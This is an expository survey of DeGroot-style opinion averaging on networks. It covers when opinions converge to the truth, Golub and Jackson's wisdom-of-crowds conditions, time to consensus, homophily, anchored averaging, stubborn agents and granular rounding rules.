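An opinion's expected squared error is proportional to the sum of its squared influence weights. When all agents update simultaneously, an agent's opinion therefore converges to the truth in mean square exactly when this sum tends to zero, or equivalently when the largest weight does. When agents update at random times, it converges in mean square exactly when the expected sum tends to zero.

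The largest weight matters even when signals don't have a finite variance. *A Novel Extension of Randomly Weighted Average* (2013) states a lemma for independent signals from one distribution with a finite mean. Its background conditions include each individual weight tending to zero. If the largest weight also tends to zero, the weighted average converges to the mean in probability.

If each agent's influence on i fades, i's opinion cannot settle on a wrong value. Suppose that signals are bounded, everyone updates simultaneously, and i's opinion settles at some F. The covariance between i's opinion and any one signal is proportional to that signal's weight in the opinion, so it tends to zero, and F is uncorrelated with every signal. But F minus the truth is a limit of weighted sums of the signals' errors, so it is uncorrelated with itself, which means that its variance is zero and F equals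 the truth.

On infinite connected two-way networks with equal weights, an agent with bounded independent signals around it therefore either learns the truth or never settles. By contrast, in the row where each agent gives two thirds of its weight to the agent below, the first few agents keep their influence forever, so everyone settles on a number that is usually wrong.

### When they converge almost surely

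Convergence in mean square still allows large errors in infinitely many rounds. Hill proves that, for coin-toss signals, this cannot happen if the sum of squared weights, multiplied by log t, tends to zero. This condition means that the effective number of signals grows faster than the logarithm of time.

The logarithm comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the effective number n grows faster than log t, it eventually exceeds (log t)/δ². For signals between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of δ or more is then at most 2/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many such errors occur. On two-way networks with equal weights and bounded degree, n grows at least as fast as √t, which is much faster than Hill's condition requires.

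Weber gives a slightly more general form, which he calls the Hill condition. It requires the sum over all rounds of exp(−δ/Q_t) to be finite for every δ > 0, where Q_t is the sum of squared weights in round t. This condition guarantees almost sure convergence for bounded signals with any distribution.

Logarithmic growth is not enough for averaging methods in general. Suppose in each round t, someone tosses about log₂ t new coins and reports the share of heads. The reports converge to 1/2 in mean square. But the chance that all the coins in round t land heads is about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite. Because the tosses in different rounds are independent, the report almost surely equals 1 infinitely often. Hill therefore notes that his condition is the best possible of its kind, although some methods that violate it still converge.

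Unlike these reports, DeGroot opinions in successive rounds overlap heavily, but the same failure occurs in a modified row of stars. In this version, a team of about log₂ i hubs replaces each hub v_i. The hubs in a team share the same followers, and every follower listens to the whole team. One member of each team links it to the next. With suitable numbers of followers, v_1's opinion at a late time t_i consists mostly of two roughly equal parts: the average signal of the i-th team and the average signal of its followers.

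The teams grow without limit, so the largest influence weight tends to zero and v_1's opinion converges to the truth in mean square. But the chance that everyone in the i-th team starts at +1 is about 1/i. These chances sum to infinity and the teams' signals are independent, so almost surely infinitely many teams start with everyone at +1. Each of these teams brings v_1's opinion back above 0.4. Because such teams become rarer, the expected squared error can tend to zero even though the opinion never settles.

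### Large degrees that do no harm

Bounded degree is sufficient for opinions to settle on a two-way network with equal weights, but it isn't necessary. Suppose v_i has only about the cube root of i followers, so v_1,000 has 10, v_1,000,000 has 100, and degrees grow without limit. By round t, v_1 has heard from no hub beyond v_(t+1), so nobody it has heard from averages many more than t^(1/3) opinions. The general bound then limits the largest influence weight to about 0.8t^(1/3)/√t, or 0.8t^(−1/6). The effective number of signals grows at least as fast as t^(1/6), which is faster than log t, so v_1's opinion almost surely converges to the truth.

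Opinions can also settle with much larger hubs, if each new star's share of everyone in the row so far shrinks to zero quickly enough. If v_i has i² followers, that share is about 3/i, so the hundredth star contains about 3% of everyone in the first hundred stars. In the earlier example, each star contained about 99% of everyone in the row up to that point. With i² followers, a rough scaling argument suggests that by the time the walker reaches the hundredth star, its likely positions are spread over dozens of stars.

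High degrees also interfere less with convergence when a hub's neighbours have many other people to listen to. In an infinite tree where an agent k links from the centre has k + 3 neighbours, a walker who leaves an agent usually moves further out and is unlikely to return, so influence spreads quickly and no agent keeps a large share of it. This tree satisfies the square-root decay condition in the convergence theorem of Elboim and colleagues. The theorem does not mention degrees, and they use bounded degree only as a convenient way to guarantee the decay.

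With bounded independent signals, everyone in the row of stars almost surely converges to the truth if they average in pairs, although nobody settles if they follow the DeGroot rule. Elboim and colleagues note that their results for pairwise averaging need no cap on degrees if the network is *stochastically complete*, which means that the corresponding random walker cannot run off to infinity in a finite time. The row of stars meets this condition because the walker crosses from one hub to the next at a limited rate, however many followers the hubs have.

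### Slow agents can act like hubs

Even if everyone has just two neighbours, a few agents can hold a large share of the influence if they update very rarely. *Probability Theory in Statistical Physics, Percolation, and Other Random Topics* (2020), a survey of the mathematician Charles Newman's research, describes an example with agents on a line. They follow the *voter model*, in which each agent holds one of two opinions and occasionally copies a random neighbour. Each agent's average waiting time between updates is chosen at random at the start and then stays fixed.

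For given starting opinions and waiting times, the probability that an agent holds a particular opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions. The weights are the probabilities of finding a walker at each agent, if the walker waits at each one for that agent's typical time. The probability of holding the opinion therefore behaves like an opinion under the DeGroot rule when some agents give nearly all their weight to themselves.

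Renato Fontes, Marco Isopi and Newman proved that the probability keeps changing forever, even from random starting opinions, if and only if the waiting times are heavy-tailed, so that extremely slow agents are not too rare. In *Random walks with strongly inhomogeneous rates and singular diffusions* (2002), they study the walker when the waiting times have an infinite mean. On large enough scales, it spends its time at randomly placed traps, which are the slowest agents it has visited.

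A trap, like a star in the row of hubs, holds the walker long enough for one agent's signal to dominate, until the walker reaches a stronger trap further away. The theorem for bounded degree excludes such traps by assuming that agents weight the opinions they hear equally, so an agent with few neighbours cannot put nearly all their weight on their own opinion.

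## What happens in very large finite populations

A finite connected group always settles if agents give some weight to their own opinions. The rings of zeros and ones and the row of stars therefore can't keep opinions changing forever in a finite network, but both still cause problems when the network is large. With the rings, the agents on the line take an enormous number of rounds to settle. The agents in the row of stars settle on an opinion about as accurate as the average of four signals, however many people take part.

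### The line, cut off at one million

If we keep only the agents within distance one million of agent 0 on the line whose rings end at powers of ten, we have 2,000,001 agents in six rings. The agents in the outermost ring start with opinion 1. Every agent follows the equal-thirds rule except the two at the ends, who average only two opinions.

The missing agents make almost no difference at first, because even in round 3.1 billion the walker is typically only about 45,000 places from the middle. Agent 0's opinion therefore swings as it does on the infinite line, from 0.02 to 0.79, 0.18, 0.81 and 0.19. After that, the outermost ring dominates, and the opinion rises to 0.84 in round 310 billion and 0.90 in round one trillion, approaching 0.909, the share of agents who started at 1.

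Each of the six rings dominates in turn, which makes five large swings. If a round took one second, agent 0's opinion would reach 0.79 within an hour, 0.18 after three and a half days, 0.81 after a year and 0.19 after a century. It would come within 0.01 of its final value after roughly 30,000 years.

Adding more agents doesn't bring the final opinion closer to any fixed number. If the line ends at distance ten million, the outermost ring starts at 0 and everyone settles at 0.091. If it ends at a hundred million, everyone settles at 0.909 again. The final opinion keeps swinging as the population grows, just as opinions on the infinite line keep swinging over time.

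### When a growing crowd approaches the truth

With independent signals, the final opinion on the same finite line is about as accurate as the average of nearly two million signals, because the agents have almost equal final weights. Golub and Jackson give a general condition for this kind of accuracy.

Golub and Jackson consider a sequence of ever larger networks, in each of which opinions settle whatever their starting values. The signals in each network are independent but not necessarily identically distributed. They lie between 0 and 1, and have the truth μ as their mean and a variance of at least some fixed σ² > 0. Golub and Jackson call the sequence *wise* if the largest gap between anyone's final opinion and μ tends to zero in probability. They prove that the sequence is wise if and only if the largest final influence weight tends to zero.

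The proof for strongly connected networks bounds the variance of the final opinion in terms of s, the largest final weight. A signal between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, and the squared weights sum to at most s, so the final opinion has variance at most s/4. If s tends to zero, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the opinion approaches μ. If s stays above some c > 0 in infinitely many of the networks, the variance in those networks is at least σ²c². Since opinions lie between 0 and 1, their variance would have to tend to zero if they approached μ in probability, so they do not. Only this second half needs the lower bound σ² on signal variance, which rules out a dominant agent who already knows the truth.

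On two-way networks where each agent weights its neighbors equally, final weights are proportional to degree. A sequence of such networks is therefore wise exactly when the largest degree, divided by the sum of all degrees, tends to zero. Agents with very many neighbors don't prevent this if the sum of all degrees grows faster than their own degrees.

When weights are unequal or links run one way, a small group can dominate because everyone gives some weight to its opinions. Golub and Jackson call a group *prominent* if, after some number of rounds, every outsider's opinion puts positive weight on the group's starting opinions. If that weight is at least a fixed α > 0 in every network, and the group's size never exceeds a fixed number, the sequence of networks is not wise.

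This follows from the balance equation for final weights. Let B be the group's total final weight. Outsiders hold the remaining 1 − B and pass on at least a share α of it to the group, so B ≥ α(1 − B), and therefore B ≥ α/(1 + α). Suppose ten commentators together receive a tenth of everyone else's attention. They then have at least 1/11 of the final weight, so the final opinion is no more accurate than an average of 1,210 signals, even in a population of billions.

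Golub and Jackson also give examples in which the attention an agent receives is a poor guide to its influence. In one, a leader gives a share δ of its attention to its followers, split equally, and keeps the rest for itself. Each follower gives a share a to the leader and keeps the rest. The leader's final weight is a/(a + δ). If each follower gives the leader 1% of its attention and the leader gives its followers 1% of its attention in total, the leader has half the influence. It still has half if the two shares stay equal while shrinking towards zero as the population grows, although it is then no longer prominent after one round.

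Another example is a finite version of the row in which each agent gives most of its weight to the agent below. If that weight is 2/3, the bottom agent again has about half the influence. Yet only the bottom agent and its one neighbour put weight directly on its opinion, which takes n − 1 rounds to reach everyone in a row of n agents.

These examples suggest two conditions, and Golub and Jackson prove that a sequence of networks satisfying both is wise. *Balance* requires that no small group receive unboundedly more attention from the rest of society than it gives back. *Minimal out-dispersion* requires every large enough finite group to give at least a fixed share of its attention to any set that contains almost everyone. The row satisfies balance but not minimal out-dispersion, because its bottom agents listen only to each other.

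### The row of stars, cut off

The row of stars fails the condition for two-way networks. Suppose the row ends after k stars and hub v_i has 100^i followers. The last hub then has about 99% of all followers. Each link adds 1 to the degree of the agent at each end, so the last hub's degree is nearly half the sum of degrees. Its final weight is about 0.495 for any k.

With four stars, the population is about 101 million. Everyone settles on a weighted average of signals, with 49.5% of the weight on v_4's signal, 0.5% on v_3's, and almost all the rest on followers' signals, whose average is almost exactly the truth. If signals are +1 or −1 with equal probability, everyone ends up near +0.5 or −0.5, depending on v_4's signal. A fifth star would add ten billion people, and the outcome would then depend on v_5's signal instead.

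In the construction of Elboim and colleagues, the stars grow even faster, so the last hub's final weight approaches 1/2.

### Letting time or the population grow first

Golub and Jackson's theorem takes the limit in time first and then the limit in population. In *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect*, Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019) reverse this order by fixing the number of rounds and letting the population grow. They argue that this is more realistic for large populations, because the time needed for consensus usually grows with the population. After the fixed number of rounds, the average opinion of the whole crowd approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the largest share any one agent has in that average tends to zero.

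Taking the two limits in a different order can give the opposite answer. Bullo and colleagues use a mirror image of the same row, with 2/3 of each agent's weight on the next agent to the right. After any fixed number of rounds, only a few agents have heard from the right-hand end, so in a long enough row the average opinion is close to the truth. But if the row settles first, the last agent has about half the influence. In a simulation with 100 agents, the average stayed near the truth for a number of rounds proportional to the length of the row, then settled away from it.

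A single agent's opinion behaves the same way. If the row extends forever to the right, influence keeps moving right and spreading out, so every agent almost surely learns the truth. In a finite row, however long, influence eventually reaches the end, and the opinion's accuracy falls to that of an average of about three signals.

The reverse can also happen, with a crowd that is badly wrong at first becoming very accurate in the end. Bullo and colleagues join a star to a group in which everyone listens to everyone else. For example, let the star's centre have 999 followers and one link to a member of a group of 1,000. The followers don't count their own opinions, so after one round they all hold the centre's signal, which then makes up about half of the population's average. But the group has so many internal links that the centre's final weight is only 1/1,001.

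A crowd can even be accurate both after any fixed number of rounds and in the end, but wrong in between. In another of their examples, everyone below the top of a branching hierarchy listens only to the person directly above, while the person at the top listens to the bottom layer. With 15 layers, the hierarchy has 32,767 people, and in round 14 all 16,384 people in the bottom layer hold the top person's starting opinion. Adding layers delays this error, so it does not appear in any fixed round once the hierarchy is large enough. The top person's weight in the final opinion shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of layers.

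In two-way networks with equal weights, a crowd with no dominant agent after the first round cannot acquire one later. Bullo and colleagues prove that if every agent's average influence over the population is at most a after one round, it is at most 2√a in every later round. They apply this to networks that grow as newcomers link to existing members. If newcomers choose members with probability proportional to their degree, the largest degree grows only like √n and the crowd stays accurate. If the probability rises faster than in proportion to degree, one member ends up linked to a positive fraction of the population, and the crowd does not stay accurate.

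### How long agreement takes

Whether the final opinion matters in practice depends on how long a population takes to reach it. The table gives results on the expected time until the highest and lowest opinions differ by at most ε. The first four rows are from Elboim and colleagues and assume that agents update at random times. The last row is from their work on pairwise averaging. The population size is n, and the largest degree is D.

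| Network | Starting opinions | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any connected two-way network with equal weights | Any, between 0 and 1 | At most about 4Dn² log₂(1/ε) |
| A particular one-way network | Zeros on the left, ones on the right | Exponential in n |
| Two-way, equal weights, bounded degree | Independent, bounded signals | At most a fixed power of (log n)/ε |
| Two stars joined by a long path | Independent signals of +1 or −1 | At least of order n² |
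| Any connected network, with pairwise averaging | Independent, bounded signals | At most of order (log n)²/ε⁴ |

The n² in the first row comes from comparing two bounds on disagreement in a network with m links and no two agents more than L links apart. If opinions start within a range of 1, the expected average squared difference across a link is at most 1/(2t) at time t. If two agents still differ by more than 1/2, the differences along the shortest path between them add up to more than 1/2, so their squares add up to more than 1/(4L). The probability of such a gap at time t is therefore at most 2mL/t. Since m is at most Dn/2 and L is less than n, a time of order Dn² is enough to halve the gap, and each further halving takes at most about as long.

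Random timing also makes the final opinion vary, but usually only slightly. For fixed starting opinions between −1 and 1, its variance is at most D/m, which is twice the ratio of largest degree to total degree in Golub and Jackson's condition. So in a two-way network without dominant hubs, random timing also has little effect on the final opinion.

One-way links can make agreement extremely slow even if each agent listens to at most three others. In the example behind the second row, agents stand in a line, and those on either side of the middle listen to both neighbours and to the agent two places farther from the middle. The imaginary walker therefore drifts away from the middle. If we ignore the ends of the line, its chance of ever getting k places closer to the middle is (√2 − 1)^k, which is about 7 × 10^−20 for k = 50. With only 101 agents, the two halves would disagree for something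 like 10^19 rounds.

Independent signals speed up agreement because each agent can learn the truth from those nearby, without hearing from the whole population. On a ring of agents, as on the line, an opinion's chance of being off by ε at time t falls roughly like exp(−ε²√t). For all n agents to be close to the truth, this chance must be below about 1/n, which requires a time of order (log n)²/ε⁴. Elboim and colleagues prove that rings need time of this order, both with random updating and with pairwise averaging.

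In a ring of one billion agents who follow the equal-thirds rule and whose starting opinions are set by coin tosses, all opinions are within 0.1 of each other after about 700,000 rounds, although by then nobody has heard from anyone more than 700,000 places away. If one half of the ring starts at 0 and the other half at 1, reaching the same level of agreement takes about 2 × 10^17 rounds.

Hubs can remove this advantage. In the fourth row of the table, each of the two stars has n followers, and a path of n links joins their centres. Each centre's followers repeat its own signal back to it, so if the centres start with opposing opinions, they stay well apart for a time of order n², which is how long influence takes to cross the path.

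Elboim and colleagues also simulate pairwise averaging on a 100 by 100 torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In runs up to time 600, a random start of zeros and ones leads to agreement much sooner than a patterned one. A pattern as wide as the grid fades very slowly. If the left half started at 0 and the right half at 1, the expected opinions in the middle of the two halves would still differ by about 0.39 at time 600.

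Fast agreement also depends on extreme signals being rare. Zuo studies pairwise averaging when signals are independent and have a p-th moment of at most 1. For a fixed ε, the expected time to agreement is at most of order n^max(3−p, 2/p), apart from logarithmic factors, and on rings it can be that long. This bound is n^1.5 for p = 1.5, n for p = 2 and √n for p = 4. If only the first moment is bounded, the time can be of order n², as long as from the worst possible start.

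On a ring, the exponent 2/p comes from the time the largest signal takes to fade. Among n agents, that signal can be about n^(1/p), and after time t the averaging has spread it over about √t agents. Its effect is then about n^(1/p)/√t, which becomes small after a time of order n^(2/p). When p is below 2, a rarer event matters more. With probability of order n^(1−p), some signal is as large as n and takes a time of order n² to spread around the whole ring, so this event adds a term of order n^(3−p) to the expected time.

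### Groups that listen mostly to themselves

*Homophily* is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2012) find that homophily slows agreement, while the overall density of links does not affect its speed.

Their islands model makes the reason visible. A population consists of m equal groups, and two people are linked with probability p if they belong to the same group and q if they don't. Golub and Jackson measure homophily by

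h = (p − q) / (p + (m − 1)q).

In large networks of this kind, differences between the groups' average opinions shrink to about h times their previous size each round. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves h unchanged, because people with ten times as many friends in every group still divide their attention among the groups in the same proportions.

In the earlier example of two communities, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, h is 1/2, so the difference between the communities falls below 1% of its original size in seven rounds. If q drops to 0.006, h rises to 0.98 and the same reduction takes about 230 rounds. *How Homophily Affects Diffusion and Learning in Networks* (2008) proves that homophily gives a lower bound on the time to consensus in arbitrary networks, not just in random ones like these.

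In *Interlacing Committees with Edge-Expansion*, Bielous and Meir (2026) use the DeGroot rule to study how an elected committee might connect or divide its voters. They bound the time to consensus using *edge expansion*, which is the number of links between two parts of the population per person in the smaller part, minimized over all ways of dividing the population in two. A single link between two tight groups is an extreme case of low expansion. If the expansion is x, a population of n people takes time at least of order n/x and at most of order n² log n/x² to reach consensus.

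In this version of the rule, each of the n agents gives every neighbor a weight of 1/(2(n − 1)) and puts the remaining weight on their own opinion. Suppose two groups of 1,000 agents have all possible links within each group but only one link between them. The difference between the groups' average opinions then takes about nine million rounds to fall to 1% of its initial value. If all 2,000 agents were linked to each other, it would take seven rounds.

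Slow agreement can still be accurate. In the example with one link, everyone's final weight is equal, so the final opinion is as accurate as possible. Golub and Jackson note that speed and accuracy are independent in general. If everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's opinion at once, including any error in it. If everyone gives almost all their weight to themselves and spreads the rest equally over the population, a large population gets very close to the truth, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

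### When the network itself changes

All these results assume that people keep the same acquaintances and weights. *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) lets the weights vary randomly from round to round, as long as the pattern of variation stays the same over time. A large crowd then ends up near the truth if and only if the average influence of its most influential member tends to zero as the crowd grows.

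That condition has to apply to whoever turns out to be most influential. Suppose that in the first round everyone copies the same randomly drawn person. Each person's influence, averaged over all possible draws, is only 1/n, but everyone still ends up with that one person's signal.

Random encounters can help opinions converge when a fixed network has few links. In Mudekereza's simplest example, two neighbours usually keep their own opinions, but when they happen to meet, each gives a small weight to the other's. Without these meetings, the difference between their opinions would never change. If the weight is 5% and they meet at random, on average one day in ten, each meeting reduces the difference by a tenth, so it typically halves in a little over two months.

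In well-connected networks, random changes tend to slow learning and can even cause lasting disagreement. But Mudekereza also finds that small amounts of randomness are often enough to bring about consensus and improve its accuracy. By contrast, a 2019 paper by Huang and colleagues concluded that large societies with randomly changing networks almost always miss the truth, even if the network favours nobody. The timing of encounters can also matter. If each round's network is an independent draw from the same distribution, whether the group will reach consensus can be predicted from who listens to whom at the start, so Mudekereza recommends starting attempts to improve learning early.

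## Changes to the averaging rule and what they repair

Under the DeGroot rule, agents always move all the way to the average of the opinions they hear, however small the change and wherever they started. On the line, opinions can therefore drift forever. The drift stops if agents keep giving some weight to their starting opinion, ignore small differences, or adopt the majority opinion instead of averaging. But these changes make agents learn less accurately or disagree permanently, and usually both.

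### Holding on to the starting opinion

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule in which each agent gives a fixed share 1 − a of its weight to its own starting opinion and only the remaining share a to the usual average:

f_(t+1)(i) = (1 − a) f_0(i) + a Σ_j P(i,j) f_t(j), where a is less than 1.

With this *anchored averaging*, every agent settles on every network and from every bounded start. The anchor (1 − a) f_0(i) is the same in every round, so an agent's opinion changes only because the opinions it hears have changed. Its change in one round equals the weighted average of their changes in the previous round, multiplied by a. The largest change in the population therefore shrinks each round to at most a times its previous size. Changes that shrink this fast have a finite sum, so each opinion approaches a limit.

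By the same reasoning, the largest gap between anyone's opinion and its limit is multiplied by at most a each round. With a = 0.9, every opinion after 44 rounds differs from its limit by less than 1% of the starting range. The proof uses only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so it also holds for networks with hubs and one-way links.

If the imaginary walker stops for good with probability 1 − a before each step, the final weight of agent j in agent i's opinion is the probability that a walker from i stops at j. With a = 0.9, the walker takes nine steps on average. If, apart from the anchor, each agent on the line averages only its two neighbours' opinions, the walker typically stops about three places from its start. An agent's own signal then makes up 23% of its final opinion, and the weight of other signals is multiplied by 0.63 with each further place.

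Such an opinion is only as accurate as the average of about eight signals, however long people talk. Without anchors, an opinion on the line reaches that accuracy after about 22 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds it is as accurate as the average of 177 signals. The table shows the effect of other anchors, with gaps measured in standard deviations of a single signal.

| Weight a on neighbours | Worth of final opinion, in signals | Typical final gap between neighbours | Rounds to come within 1% |
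| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.16 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 28 | 0.027 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 89 | 0.005 | 4,603 |

On the line, an agent's final opinion is as accurate as the average of (1 + a)^(3/2)/(1 − a)^(1/2) independent signals, where 1 − a is the anchor, the fixed weight each agent puts on its own signal. Making this number ten times larger requires an anchor about a hundred times weaker. A better-connected network can also raise the number, but never above 1/(1 − a)^2, because an agent's own signal always keeps a weight of at least 1 − a. With a = 0.9, the limit is 100 signals on any network.

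The rings of zeros and ones no longer prevent opinions from settling. If the rings end at powers of ten and a is 0.9, agent 0 settles at about 0.007, while agents deep inside a ring of ones settle near 1. Each agent settles at an average of the opinions around it, and distant parts of the line never agree.

### One agent who never changes

An anchored agent behaves as if it also listened to a private adviser who forever repeats the agent's starting opinion. A *stubborn agent*, who never changes its opinion but whom others can hear, has far more influence.

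If one agent always holds the opinion c and everyone else follows the DeGroot rule, the walker stops when it reaches the stubborn agent. After t rounds, an agent's opinion is a weighted average of c and other agents' starting opinions, where the weight on c is the probability that the walker has stopped by then. On a finite connected network the walker is certain to reach the stubborn agent eventually, so everyone converges to c. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *Granular DeGroot Dynamics*, a rewritten version of their *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) weakens the assumptions and extends the result to a model in which each agent's opinion is a random 0 or 1.

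The proof also works on an infinite network if the random walk is recurrent. On the line, one stubborn agent therefore makes everyone settle, even if their starting opinions form rings of zeros and ones. But they all settle at the stubborn agent's opinion, c, so the information in infinitely many independent signals is lost.

Convergence to the stubborn agent's opinion takes a long time. Suppose the stubborn agent holds opinion 1, everyone else starts at 0, and agents average only their neighbours' opinions. On the line, an agent 100 places away reaches 0.32 after 10,000 rounds and 0.9 after about 630,000. The walk on the square grid is also recurrent, but it returns much more slowly. After a million rounds on the grid, even an immediate neighbour of the stubborn agent has reached only slightly more than 0.8.

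On the three-dimensional grid, a random walker who starts next to the stubborn agent reaches it with probability about 0.34. If the other agents start with bounded independent signals, that neighbour's opinion settles 34% of the way from the truth to the stubborn agent's opinion c. The opinion of an agent ten places away along an axis moves about 3% of the way. On the tree where each agent has three neighbours, the opinion of the stubborn agent's neighbour moves halfway, and the effect halves with each further link. A stubborn agent doesn't stop the endless swings on these networks either, because the walker may never reach it. Part of the influence keeps moving outward, so suitable starting opinions can keep everyone else's opinions changing.

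Two stubborn agents with different opinions prevent agreement even in a finite group. Suppose agents stand on a line, and the stubborn agents at positions 0 and 10 hold opinions 0 and 1. An agent at position j between them settles at j/10, the probability that its walker reaches position 10 before position 0. Mossel and Tamuz pose a related research problem in which two companies each bribe k agents to hold a chosen opinion. One company wants to raise the sum of final opinions, and the other wants to lower it. If both companies bribe the same agent, that agent ignores the bribes and averages honestly.

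Small errors in hearing can also have large effects. If everyone hears each neighbour's opinion as higher than it is by a small amount β, all opinions rise by β every round. On a finite connected network, a single agent with this bias is enough to make opinions rise forever. On the line, the biased agent's error grows by β each time the walker returns to it, which happens about √(2t/π) times in t rounds. With β = 0.01, its opinion is about 0.8 too high after 10,000 rounds and keeps rising. On the three-dimensional grid, the walker visits its starting place only about 1.5 times in total, so the error from the same bias never exceeds 0.016.

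### Ignoring small differences

Stubborn agents and biased listeners can have unlimited influence under the DeGroot rule because everyone passes on changes of any size. Amir and colleagues studied two rules that prevent this.

In the first version of their paper, Amir and colleagues let agents ignore gaps up to some size ε. An agent compares its neighbours' average with its own opinion two rounds earlier. If the two are within ε, the agent returns to that earlier opinion. Otherwise it moves towards the average but stops ε short of it. The comparison uses the opinion from two rounds earlier for technical reasons related to simultaneous updating.

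In the latest version, from January 2024, Amir and colleagues round opinions to multiples of 1/m. Each agent rounds the opinions it hears, averages them, and rounds the result, breaking ties by picking the value closer to its current opinion. With m = 10, an agent at 0.3 whose neighbours' opinions average 0.34 stays at 0.3, and moves to 0.4 only if that average exceeds 0.35. The rule is called *granular DeGroot*, and the version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, *Granular DeGroot dynamics* (2025), is named after it.

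Both rules satisfy a condition that Amir and colleagues call *robustness*. Let x be an agent's opinion two rounds ago, z its new opinion, and g its neighbours' average in the round between. Robustness requires fixed positive numbers γ and η such that

η|z − x| ≤ (x − v)² − (z − v)²

for every v within γ of g. With v = g, this means that a move must reduce the squared distance to the neighbours' average by at least η times the length of the move.

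For the rule that ignores gaps up to ε, suppose x is above g + ε, so that z = g + ε. The right-hand side equals (x − z)(x + z − 2v). The second factor is at least 2(z − v), and hence at least 2(ε − γ), so the inequality holds with η = 2(ε − γ) for any γ below ε. If x is within ε of g, the agent returns to x and both sides are zero. For rounding, γ and η can both be 1/(4md²), where d is the largest degree.

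The DeGroot rule is not robust because it sets z = g, so a move of length s reduces the squared distance by s², which is less than ηs when s is small. This is how opinions on the line can drift forever in shrinking steps. Steps of 0.24/t add up to infinity, but their squares add up to less than 0.1.

### Why robust rules settle

The proof measures disagreement by an energy, the sum of (f_(t+1)(i) − f_t(j))² over all ordered pairs of neighbours (i, j). The energy compares opinions from successive rounds so that the calculation works when everyone updates at once.

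For fixed neighbours' opinions in round t, the sum of their squared distances from a number u is smallest when u is their average g, and rises with (u − g)². Agent i's part of the energy changes between rounds only because its opinion from round t + 1 replaces its opinion from round t − 1. By robustness, the energy falls by at least η times the distance between these two opinions. The energy is never negative, so on a finite network each agent's moves from one even round to the next have a finite total length, as do its moves between odd rounds. Its opinions in even rounds therefore converge, as do those in odd rounds, but the two limits can differ because agents may keep alternating.

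On an infinite network the energy can be infinite, so the proof picks one agent and multiplies each link's contribution by r to the power of the link's distance from that agent, with r slightly below 1. An agent's links then count slightly unequally, which can shift the point of lowest energy away from g by at most 1 − r if opinions lie between 0 and 1. The inequality has to hold for every v within γ of g to cover this shifted point as well.

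The weighted energy is finite if the network has *sub-exponential growth*, meaning that the number of agents within distance R eventually grows more slowly than any exponential function of R. Lines and grids satisfy this, but trees with three or more neighbours per agent don't. On a network with sub-exponential growth and bounded degree, every agent therefore settles up to alternation whenever the initial opinions are bounded. On the line with the rule that ignores gaps up to ε, the proof bounds an agent's total movement over all two-round steps by 8/ε². For ε = 0.1 this bound is 800, which is crude for opinions between 0 and 1 but still finite.

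A small example shows how rounding affects agreement. Suppose that agents on the line average their two neighbours' opinions and round to tenths, starting with a large block of zeros next to a large block of ones. Compare their opinions with a pattern that has 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 on five successive agents at the edge of the zeros. In this pattern, the neighbours of the agent at 0.3 average 0.35, which is a tie, so the agent stays at 0.3. The agents at 0.1 and 0.6 also have ties and stay where they are, as does the agent at 0 if its other neighbour is also at 0. The actual opinions start at or below this pattern. Raising some opinions never lowers anyone's new opinion under this rule, so the actual opinions remain at or below the pattern forever.

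An agent who starts at least four places from the nearest agent with the other opinion never changes opinion. Agent 0 in the powers-of-ten rings therefore stays at 0, and agents deep inside the rings of ones stay at 1. Finer rounding increases this distance only slowly, to 14 places for hundredths and 45 for thousandths.

Rounding also limits how far a stubborn agent's influence spreads. If the stubborn agent holds 1 and everyone else on the line starts at 0, rounding to tenths leaves everyone four or more places away at 0 forever. Amir and colleagues simulate a 100 by 100 grid with links in all eight directions, random starting opinions between 0 and 1, and one stubborn agent at 0. When agents round to hundredths, the stubborn agent affects only a limited area, but under the DeGroot rule its influence keeps spreading.

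### Learning despite stubborn agents and misperception

Agents who ignore small differences cannot learn the truth exactly, so Amir and colleagues require only approximate learning, meaning that an agent's opinion eventually stays within δ of the truth with probability at least 1 − ρ. They prove that, for any positive δ and ρ, a small enough ε, or a large enough m, achieves this for all but finitely many agents, even if finitely many agents don't follow the rule.

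The theorem assumes independent bounded signals and an infinite connected two-way network of bounded degree. It also requires slower growth than the convergence result does. For every α > 0, the number of agents within distance R of any agent must be below exp(R^α) once R is large enough, with the same threshold for R around every agent. A network that grows like exp(√R) therefore meets the growth condition for convergence but not the one for learning.

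| | First version | Latest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rule | Ignore gaps up to ε | Round to multiples of 1/m |
| Agents who break the rule | Finitely many who never change | Finitely many who act arbitrarily within a bounded range |
| Errors in hearing that do no harm | Up to 0.9ε, for all other agents | Less than 1/(2m) |

Rounding is a simple way to correct misperception. If neighbours hold multiples of one tenth and an agent hears 0.3 as 0.34, it rounds this back to 0.3 before averaging. Agents who behave arbitrarily require only a short extra argument. Replacing them all with stubborn agents at the bottom of the possible range gives a lower bound on the real opinions, and replacing them with stubborn agents at the top gives an upper bound. If distant agents end up near the truth in both cases, they also do so under the actual behaviour. The latest version keeps the rule that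 ignores gaps up to ε as a second example.

The proof that agents learn splits time at about round δ/(3ε), where ε is 1/(2m) for rounding. Up to then, the new rule differs from the DeGroot rule by at most ε per round, so the opinions the two rules produce stay within about δ/3 of each other. If this stage is long enough, DeGroot averaging brings most opinions close to the truth by the end of it. Afterwards, little energy is left near a typical agent, so its opinion can move only slightly. Stubborn agents whose influence has not reached that agent by then can have little effect on its opinion.

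A smaller ε allows more averaging, which improves accuracy but gives false opinions more time to spread. In the proof, the distance beyond which agents are safe from stubborn ones is slightly more than 1/γ. The latest version shows that the number of stubborn agents doesn't matter if all of them are at least that far away, so even infinitely many do limited damage if they are sparse enough.

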